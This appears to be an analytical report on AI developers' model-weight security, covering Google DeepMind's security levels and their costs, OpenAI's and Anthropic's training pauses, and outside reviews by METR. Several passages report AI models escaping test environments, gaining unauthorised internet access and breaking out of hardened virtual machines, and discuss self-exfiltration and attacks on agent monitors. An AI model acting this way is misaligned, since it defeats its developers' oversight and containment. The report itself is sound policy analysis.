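| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be very capable thieves |
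| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings | No threshold | 2 | 2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | 3 | 3 | The speed-up would come from whole systems, so the weights alone are worth less |
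| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | 4 | 4 | Google gives no reason, and recommends "exceptional security" despite the cost |

Google DeepMind's list of framework versions ends with 3.1, and Google does not appear to have published a later one as of early December 2026. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google recommends no particular security level for these.

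The numbers have hardly changed since 2025, but the threshold for Level 3 has. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) applied it to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Since version 3.0, the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and the framework no longer includes the example. A model capable of doubling the pace of research might therefore not reach the threshold until research had actually accelerated. Google sets earlier alert thresholds to reduce this problem. But controls such as limits on outgoing data take a long time to build, so a late trigger could mean the security work starts late.

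In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. So by Google's own assessment, the Level 3 recommendation apparently doesn't apply yet.

Google is unusually open about weighing security against innovation. Its reasons for four of the five levels mention that security can hold back innovation. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal the model, but recommends a level aimed at weaker attackers because stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much. Google's levels therefore reflect how much security it thinks is worth the harm to innovation, and may not be meant to stop the strongest attackers who want the model.

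### What Level 2+ adds

Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives six examples of what it may include:

- dedicated insider-risk teams
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by testers who imitate well-resourced adversaries
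- active searches for intruders, with incident response at all hours

These are nearly the same attackers that RAND's SL3 should usually stop, namely cybercrime syndicates and insiders. But Google designed the Level 2+ measures to "address risks" from them, which is a weaker aim than usually stopping them. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. At Level 2+, a dishonest researcher might therefore have passed a background check and be monitored by an insider-risk team, but still be able to open the weights without a colleague's approval. Anthropic listed that kind of approval among its ASL-3 controls in 2025.

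When Google raised its recommended security level for weapons from 2 to 2+, it kept its old explanation almost word for word. It still argues that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be as capable at theft as the attackers in RAND's third tier. That explains why Google didn't recommend Level 3, but not why Level 2 had become too low. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a more capable group steals the model and posts it online, where a would-be weapon maker could download it.

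Google did little to publicise the change. In April 2026 it added a note about version 3.1 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had announced version 3.0. The note covers the tracked capability levels and the fuller account of risk management, but not Level 2+. Google would probably have mentioned Level 2+ if it had just paid for a large new programme to protect against insiders, so the omission slightly favours the view that Level 2+ describes security Google already had.

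In its framework, Google gives background checks as an example of the additional measures at Level 2+, but elsewhere counts them among its existing "baseline controls" against insiders who might misuse a model. So at least one of the six examples probably required little or no new spending.

### Recommendation or commitment?

Google describes its levels as recommendations for the whole field, but it also uses them to decide whether its own models are acceptable for further development or release. A model that has crossed a threshold is acceptable if its weights have the recommended level of security, if Google judges the security adequate for another reason, or if Google decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

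One reason Google gives for finding security adequate is that it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. Suppose Google and two rivals each have a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and all three protect their models at Level 2+. Google could accept its security because it matches the rivals', and spend nothing on reaching Level 3. If the rivals had the same rule, they could do the same.

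The recommended level is therefore a default that Google can depart from on its own judgement. This is weaker than a commitment but stronger than a general aim, because Google has to judge its security adequate before it continues. In version 3.1, Google made the rule slightly firmer by removing "for example" from "if, for example", the phrase that introduced the conditions in version 3.0 and left room for unlisted grounds. However, Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 that it might pause development or deployment until it had adequate protections, and neither later version repeats this.

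### Which level Google meets now

Google made its clearest public statement about its own security level in August 2025, when it could not yet rule out that a new model had crossed the weapons threshold. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that its model security had "already been aligned with RAND SL2", which it described as the level its framework required. The framework itself uses the weaker word "recommend".

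Crossing a threshold leads to new security spending only if the recommended security level is above what the company already has. Google had a model that might have crossed a threshold, but by its own account it already met the recommended level, SL2. That level should stop a single professional with a budget of up to $10,000, and a company of Google's size would very likely have met it without a safety framework.

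Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described how the company protected that model's weights but didn't give a RAND level. It listed access management, physical security, simulated attacks, device security, hardened infrastructure, rewards for reported flaws, and threat detection and response. The company had found that Gemini 3 Pro crossed none of its thresholds, so the framework didn't call for a particular level.

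Google does not appear to have publicly claimed to meet Level 2+ or Level 3. It says only that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the recommended minimums. Google's security may well be above SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack article, rates the security of leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. But SL3 should usually stop insiders, and Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no leading developer can currently stop sophisticated ones. The two assessments are compatible only if "broadly equivalent" allows a considerable gap in protection against insiders.

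### Converting a level into money

Version 3.1 contains no cost estimate or timetable for any level. Google's own examples are a better basis for estimating costs than the measures Nevo, Karpur and colleagues list in RAND's report, because Google has adopted only RAND's goals and might not take all of those measures. The table sorts Google's examples by the kind of cost they probably involve, though some entries are inferences about what a measure would require.

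| Kind of cost | Level 2+ | Added at Level 3 | Added at Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work | Insider-risk teams, background checks, simulated attacks, searches for intruders, incident response | Reviewing colleagues' requests for access | Guarding and inspecting data centres |
| Engineering | Building sandboxes and tools to check training data | Hardening infrastructure and limiting outgoing data | Isolating the weights and removing possible ways in |
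| Hardware and computing power | Running the sandboxes and data checks | Probably little | Possibly separate machines and better-protected buildings |
| Lost research speed | Probably little | Waiting for approvals and data transfers | Working through isolated systems every day |

Staff work at Level 2+ is the easiest part to price, but the headcounts used here are guesses. If the insider-risk team has 5 to 20 people, simulated attacks take another 5 to 20, and searching for intruders and responding to incidents takes 10 to 40, the total is 20 to 80 people. At the earlier rate of $0.5 million to $1 million each, they would cost $10 million to $80 million a year. Background checks would add little, since checking 2,000 people at $200 each would cost $0.4 million.

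Public information helps in estimating pay and the price of a background check, but not the number of staff, which accounts for more of the uncertainty about spending. Google mentions "dedicated insider risk teams" but does not give their size. The phrase could describe two teams of three people or five teams of twenty.

The engineering costs are even harder to estimate, because they depend on how much of Google's existing systems can be reused, which outsiders don't know. If Google already processes untrusted files in sandboxes for its other products, extending those sandboxes to AI training might take a few engineers several months. If the training systems need a new design, the work could take a large team more than a year.

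At the higher levels, the cost of slower research could exceed all the other costs. If 3,000 researchers and engineers cost $1 million each per year, and isolating the weights makes them 10% less productive, the company loses $300 million worth of work a year, nearly four times the highest staff estimate for Level 2+. If they become only 1% less productive, the loss is $30 million. An outsider can't say which is more realistic without knowing how Google would isolate the weights. Slower research is probably much of what Google means by "innovation costs". Google is in a good position to measure these costs and has apparently judged them large enough to influence the level it recommends, but it has published no figure.

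Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, but acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for that threat. A model working inside the company may already have some of the access that an outside attacker would need months to gain. Containing it could take additional monitoring and computing power, so even a good estimate of what SL3 costs could be too low for a company that also has to guard against its own models.

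### Security shared with the rest of Google

Google protects its AI models with what it calls its "common security infrastructure", which also serves the rest of the company. Even an analyst with full access to Google's accounts would have to decide how much of this shared spending to count as protection for AI models, and there are at least three reasonable ways to do that.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 2,000 central security staff who each cost $750,000 a year, or $1.5 billion in total. Its AI laboratory has 4% of the company's employees. To reach a higher security level for its models, the company hires 30 more people. An independent laboratory with the same protection would need 200 security staff of its own.

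| Way of counting | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost of the new level | 30 × $0.75m | $22.5m |
| Laboratory's share of central security | 4% × $1.5bn | $60m |
| Cost for an independent laboratory | 200 × $0.75m | $150m |

The added cost correctly measures what the company spent because of its safety framework. The independent laboratory's cost is better for comparing its protection with that of younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The share of central security is the simplest to calculate but the least informative, because it depends on how the total cost is divided. Dividing it by computing power instead of number of employees could easily raise the laboratory's share from 4% to 40%, and its cost to $600 million, without anyone's work changing. Separating these costs for Google would require far more detail than Alphabet, its parent company, gives in its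 financial filings.

Google's shared security base is a good reason to expect its models to be fairly well protected, since the company already has to defend its users' data and its other products. Google says it runs penetration tests on its infrastructure and uses the results to improve it. It can also move experienced people to an AI incident within hours, while a younger company might have to hire them. Level 2+ could add almost nothing to Google's costs, which would reflect the strength of its existing security.

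But general security doesn't automatically protect model weights. A central team may be excellent at protecting email accounts from criminals and still allow too many researchers to copy a model. Protecting weights also requires limits on who may use them, where copies may exist and how quickly data may leave, and these limits slow down the AI laboratory in particular. A large company also has more employees and connected systems, which give an intruder more places to start. If a serious attack hits another product, a shared security team may have fewer people to investigate a suspicious download of weights.

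Google gives little evidence of work specifically on protecting model weights. Of its six examples for Level 2+, only the review of training data is clearly specific to AI, and it guards against tampering more than theft. Google also mentions hardening the interfaces through which staff use unreleased models, but doesn't say how far this work has gone. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes Four Flynn, who co-wrote the September 2025 announcement, as in charge of security and privacy at Google DeepMind. This makes it more likely that the laboratory has its own security staff, but doesn't indicate how many.

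The case for strong security at Google therefore depends mostly on what readers already know about the company. Readers who were confident in Google's security before reading the framework can reasonably remain so, but they will learn very little from it about Google's security effort.

### If other developers don't follow

Google argues that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them. It is most emphatic about Level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt. The reasoning is that a thief who can't get Google's model may steal a similar one from a less careful developer.

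A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. If thefts from different developers are independent, and each developer has its own yearly chance *p* of losing its model, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 34%. That falls to 28% if only Google reduces its own chance to 1%, and to 4% if all four developers do.

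Google is therefore right that most of the benefit depends on the other developers. But in this example, Google would still remove about a fifth of the total risk by acting alone, which could be very valuable if a theft would be catastrophic. The benefit would be smaller if thieves turned to the other three developers, and larger if Google's model were the most capable, because stealing another model would then do somewhat less harm. Google also has a commercial reason to protect its models whatever its rivals do.

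The argument could still weaken the case inside Google for spending on security. A security manager who asks for the money to reach Level 4 has to explain why Google should accept slower research when its own framework says acting alone achieves little. Other developers can reason the same way, and Anthropic attaches a similar condition to its SL4 recommendation. Neither company has committed to providing that much security if the other doesn't.

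### Who would have to answer for a shortage

Outside reaction to Level 2+ has been favourable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI member writing in a personal capacity, calls the new version a meaningful improvement and says the higher level is especially valuable because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. It also says Google commits to the higher standard, which is a little too generous given how much room Google has to depart from it.

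The commentator's main criticisms concern accountability. Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed", but doesn't say when it would do so or what information they would receive. In its new governance section, which is a single paragraph, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. The commentator calls the section thin because it doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

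Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold, and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review how the company carried out the framework. Version 3.1 doesn't name any of them. Google's reports on individual models also became less specific. In August 2025, the company wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before launch. By November, it attributed the approval of Gemini 3 Pro only to "Google's internal decision making processes".

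These councils may still do the same work, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google names nobody responsible for ensuring that the security its levels call for has enough people and money. An employee who thought the insider-risk team was too small could not tell from the framework whether to complain to Google DeepMind or to Google's central security department.

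## Training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed to strengthen safeguards

Delaying a valuable training run can be better evidence of a company's priorities than a written commitment to a demanding security standard. Any developer can easily write down such a standard, but a company that delays a run gives up time and perhaps computing power. A company that cares little about security is less likely to do that.

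How much better depends on what else the company gains. A company that considers only its own interests will delay if

value it places on better safeguards + other benefits of delaying > cost of the delay

Suppose a delay costs $300 million, and one company values the better safeguards at $400 million while another values them at only $50 million. With no other benefits, only the first company delays, so readers can tell which one values the safeguards more. If good publicity and easier relations with regulators are worth another $275 million, both delay. Both also delay if the true cost is only $40 million, perhaps because the companies had other uses for their computers.

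A delay is also better evidence that a company cares about security than that it has enough security staff. A company that hired early might finish its safeguards on time and never need to delay, while one that hired late would have to choose between waiting and going ahead without them. Waiting deserves credit, but it also shows that the safeguards weren't ready.

### OpenAI's pauses from August to October

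In its post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no start date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI also delayed other research. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each project before letting it restart. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), so work on making models more capable presumably waited longest.

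OpenAI gave no figure for the pauses in either money or computing power. The 20% overhead it reported is for ongoing monitoring. Financial figures in 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business news report, give a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, so its costs were about $1.5 billion a week. If the two-week pause wasted 1% of the company's spending over that period, it cost about $29 million, and if it wasted 10%, about $290 million. The lower figure is quite possible, because chips that aren't training one model can usually do other useful work.

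The framework's rule for Critical models may have required part of the slowdown, though on 18 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI didn't say whether the largest planned run involved Astra. Some of the delay was therefore probably voluntary.

Even if the framework required the delay, it would still be informative, because OpenAI was about to rewrite the framework and could have loosened the rule first, as Anthropic had loosened its own in February.

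The two delays also had different purposes. During the two-week pause, OpenAI hardened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Most of the cost of that pause was therefore for security, though only part of the work would also help prevent theft. OpenAI held back the largest run mainly to study how its models behaved and to gather more evidence of alignment. That delay was longer and may have cost more, but it is weaker evidence about security.

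Outsiders couldn't check whether the training had stopped, or why. 刘 reported suspicions online that the pause was marketing, or that AI companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra's release. A false statement to the White House would have been risky, but this one was about the release, not the training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later releases, so its effect on products may take a long time to appear and be hard to separate from other causes.

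Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's training pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

The work done during a second pause is better documented. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments and a large effort in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found new routes to the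 internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain them.

Reuters reported that OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software. The software's maintainers can check such a claim, so it is good evidence that OpenAI did some serious testing, but it doesn't show how many employees took part. It is unclear whether the training that resumed included the large run from August.

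### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Smaller-scale research continued.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduced the passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay's main purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". This connects the delay to theft much more directly than anything in OpenAI's account of its August pauses. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei also said no incident had prompted the decision.

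Anthropic's framework didn't require the delay, so the delay is better evidence of what the company's leaders want. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time, a fairly direct admission that its security wasn't good enough for the model it was about to train. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the higher standard, and it will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer if it isn't satisfied.

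Outsiders can't easily verify this delay either, because they don't know when a company planned to start pretraining. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. That is plausible if no run was due in November, since many employees would know, but less so if the company misstated its reasons for the delay, which fewer people would know.

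Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At $1.3 million per employee per year, six weeks of work by 100 people costs $15 million.

The computing cost could be much larger or close to nothing. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $2.1 billion on compute and infrastructure in six weeks. If pretraining would have used 20% of that, the delay freed about $410 million of computing. If the company found other uses for that computing that were three-quarters as valuable, it lost about $100 million. The 20% and three-quarters figures are invented, and Anthropic has published neither.

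Readers can't split the cost of the six-week delay between security and alignment, because both kinds of work can happen at the same time. When they do, security lengthens the delay only if it takes longer than alignment. For example, if security needed six weeks and alignment two, security added four weeks. Amodei listed both aims without indicating which would take longer.

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It may have lost a good deal of revenue and research time as a result, but these decisions provide little evidence of how much it spends on protecting model weights.

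### What a delay of two to three days measures

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

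The number is small partly because Anthropic can continue its research by testing ideas on a smaller scale and using its existing models to help. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made a similar point about another of Amodei's proposals, under which a developer would wait before using each new model for AI research. During the wait, its researchers would still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

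Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the proposed repeated wait as an experiment. Lifland predicted that continuing it as AI automated more research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the single six-week delay.

These estimates cover when dangerous capabilities arrive, not the cost to Anthropic or the improvement in its security. If Anthropic used the six weeks to finish putting strict limits on outgoing data, its weights could be much safer even if dangerous models arrived only three days later. A year's delay without any security work would leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

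If, as estimated, Anthropic lost only a few days of technical progress, the delay set it back less than its six-week length might suggest. But Anthropic could still lose customers by releasing a model after its competitors, so Amodei and the forecasters may both be right.

### Other reasons to delay

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices, and that he encouraged them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He hopes competitors will then adopt the same practices. This strategy may be sincere, but it adds to the "other benefits" of visible caution that make a delay weaker evidence.

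Investors don't seem to have considered the announcement very damaging. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and the essay that announced the delay also proposed legislation, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. The announcement also couldn't have helped Anthropic sell shares in its initial public offering, which had taken place eleven days earlier.

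Politics is another possible motive. Johnson noted that the essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI, and that House Democrats had promised to make regulation a priority. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training when security hasn't kept up with a model's abilities. If Anthropic has already accepted a delay, he can argue for that more persuasively, and the company would be better prepared for such a law.

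OpenAI had similar incentives in August. Nolan wrote that the two companies appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety while both reportedly prepared to sell shares. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for help to slow development if necessary, and some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result. A company that delays to keep its staff happy may not value security much, but pressure from employees could still lead it to spend more on security.

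A delay at one company also lowers the competitive risk of a delay at another. OpenAI had only just resumed its most advanced training when Anthropic postponed its own run, so Anthropic risked losing less of its lead than if OpenAI had been training throughout the autumn.

As an invented example, suppose 30% of companies that highly value security would announce a delay like Anthropic's, and 15% of other companies would announce one for other reasons. A reader who was 50% confident that Anthropic highly values security would become 67% confident after the announcement. That is a larger change than most written standards justify, but the calculation assumes the delay was real.

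### The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in spring

Anthropic's less publicised decision to reassign staff gives better evidence about staffing. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that its security team had begun a company-wide effort in early April to harden its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers out of model training. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

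At $1.3 million each per year, three months of work by 150 people would cost about $49 million, not counting the cost of delayed features. That is also about three times as many people as the roughly 49 whom Anthropic counted in security and adjacent roles in 2025. The results Anthropic listed include computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default and fewer accounts with standing access to model weights. Both help prevent theft, so more of this cost is clearly security spending than in any of the training delays.

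The move also makes a general shortage of staff a less likely explanation for the postponement of Anthropic's moonshot research in May, since the security department could evidently draw on people from the rest of the company. But Anthropic wrote that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, and it might not have needed to borrow 150 engineers if its permanent team had been large enough. Anthropic didn't disclose how many of the engineers worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, or how many stayed.

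In 2026, models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, escaped test environments or acted without permission on real computer systems. Anthropic admitted "a failure of operational security", which shows that a standard for protecting weights may not cover other security work.

### No announced pause at Google by early September

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan wrote on 2 September that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal a pause in advanced training, after OpenAI, which implies that Google had not announced one by then.

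The lack of an announced delay at Google is very weak evidence about its security. Google may have delayed training without announcing it, and outsiders don't know its training schedule well enough to notice. Its existing security may also have been strong enough that it had less reason to wait.

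## Outside reviews, disclosure laws and financial filings

Outsiders couldn't verify the training delays because nearly everything they knew came from the companies. Independent reviewers, regulators and financial auditors see documents that the public doesn't, so they could in principle settle questions left unresolved in a framework. As of early December 2026, none appears to have publicly confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google meets its own standard for protecting model weights, or published what any of the three spends on security.

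### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". The Trust can request a review of all or part of a report.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI called "a very high bar". A report counts as significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Only one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust needs to think so.

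Anthropic removed the caveats on six of the ten security controls listed in its August 2026 report, which might be enough on its own for the report to qualify as significantly redacted. But the test for significant redaction concerns the overall level of risk, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that theft is only one part of that risk.

In a full review, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is and whether the redactions are justified. A reviewer could therefore read the six caveats and tell the public whether they matter without revealing them, which would improve on the company's own account.

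The review would still not be an attestation that the weights are secure. The reviewer reads a report and can ask follow-up questions, but the policy doesn't provide for testing any control. Anthropic also chooses reviewers for their experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, which require different skills from checking how a data centre handles its encryption keys.

A reviewer who learned what Anthropic spends on security might not be free to publish it. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to keep "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size" confidential. "Cost" here probably means the cost of a model, but Anthropic could argue that it also covers the security budget.

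The roughly annual compliance review covers only procedure, so it is even less likely to settle the question. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without reading the security sections. Anthropic promises to commission this review but does not promise to publish the result.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) is a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, published on the eve of Anthropic's share sale, that the company had activated its policy's threshold for automated AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it wrote that it had met it, because of "what we expect from future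 models" and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which it relied on here, is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years of compounded growth in one year. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

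Meeting the threshold brings into force Anthropic's own plan, which includes the moonshot security research and the central logs that AI checks for threats. It doesn't oblige the company to reach RAND SL4, which remains a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had already started on the research and the logs, so the immediate effect on security spending may be small. The main difference is for the moonshot research, which Anthropic had removed from its Roadmap goals on 19 October. Three weeks later, it met the threshold at which its policy says it will "resource and complete" such projects.

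It is unclear whether the next Risk Report now needs an outside review. The general rule applies when a report covers a model that itself crosses the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November and quoted by Zinner, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet.

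By contrast, the plan for this threshold includes Risk Reports on the progress of all the planned work, "subject to external review", and doesn't make the review depend on redactions or on a particular model. Such a review would have to cover at least the security projects. But a footnote describes the plans in that table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so Anthropic could treat the broader wording as a loose summary of the general rule. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

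### What reviewers have examined so far

Most published reviews of these companies' safety practices come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The table lists the reviews METR had published by 5 November 2026, except its tests of individual models before release.

| When | Company | What METR examined |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | A pilot report on the risk of sabotage by AI |
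| February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | A sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Part of its systems for monitoring AI agents, by attacking them |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The section on automated research in the February Risk Report |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | The section on misalignment in the August Risk Report |
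| October 2026 | OpenAI | Its systems for monitoring AI agents, by attacking them |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The section on automated research in the August Risk Report |

None of these reviews is mainly about protecting model weights from theft. Among the reviews of Risk Reports, the one from October 2026 comes closest, because it covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which has a short subsection on model weight security. Weight security matters there because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether the account made sense but not whether the controls worked.

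Reading a report also can't uncover a problem the company hasn't noticed. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that it discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

The two attacks on monitoring systems are better evidence because the testers attacked the actual systems. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. A small amount of skilled outside work could therefore find flaws that each company's own staff had missed. But this is poor evidence that either company is understaffed, because skilled testers would probably find flaws in any system this new. How quickly each company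 fixed the flaws would be more informative.

#### Access and the right to redact

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They write that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions during its review. A veto can still skew the published record, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. If reviewers wrote ten favourable reviews and ten critical ones, and the company blocked half of the critical ones, readers would see 15 reviews, two-thirds of them favourable, when the true share is half.

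There is no sign that Anthropic has used its veto like this. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research.

The terms had improved by November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

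That review shows how much a private version of a report can add to the public one. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement was true, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. A published description of a security control can mislead in the same way. A company can truthfully write that access to its weights requires a second person's approval without disclosing how many exceptions it has made.

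People can still disagree when reviewers have good access. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by early November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

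Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with outside evaluators on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Someone with that access could probably learn the rough size of the security team within days. The public might still not find out, because Anthropic cites commercial sensitivity as one reason for showing information to evaluators instead of publishing it.

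Outside access also creates some extra security work. Every organisation that can see a developer's secrets gives attackers another possible way to reach them, so the developer has to check and limit that access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

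A planned review might address security staffing and spending more directly. In August, Anthropic said it would work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents, which it blamed partly on operational security. That review was not among METR's publications by 5 November.

#### OpenAI and Google

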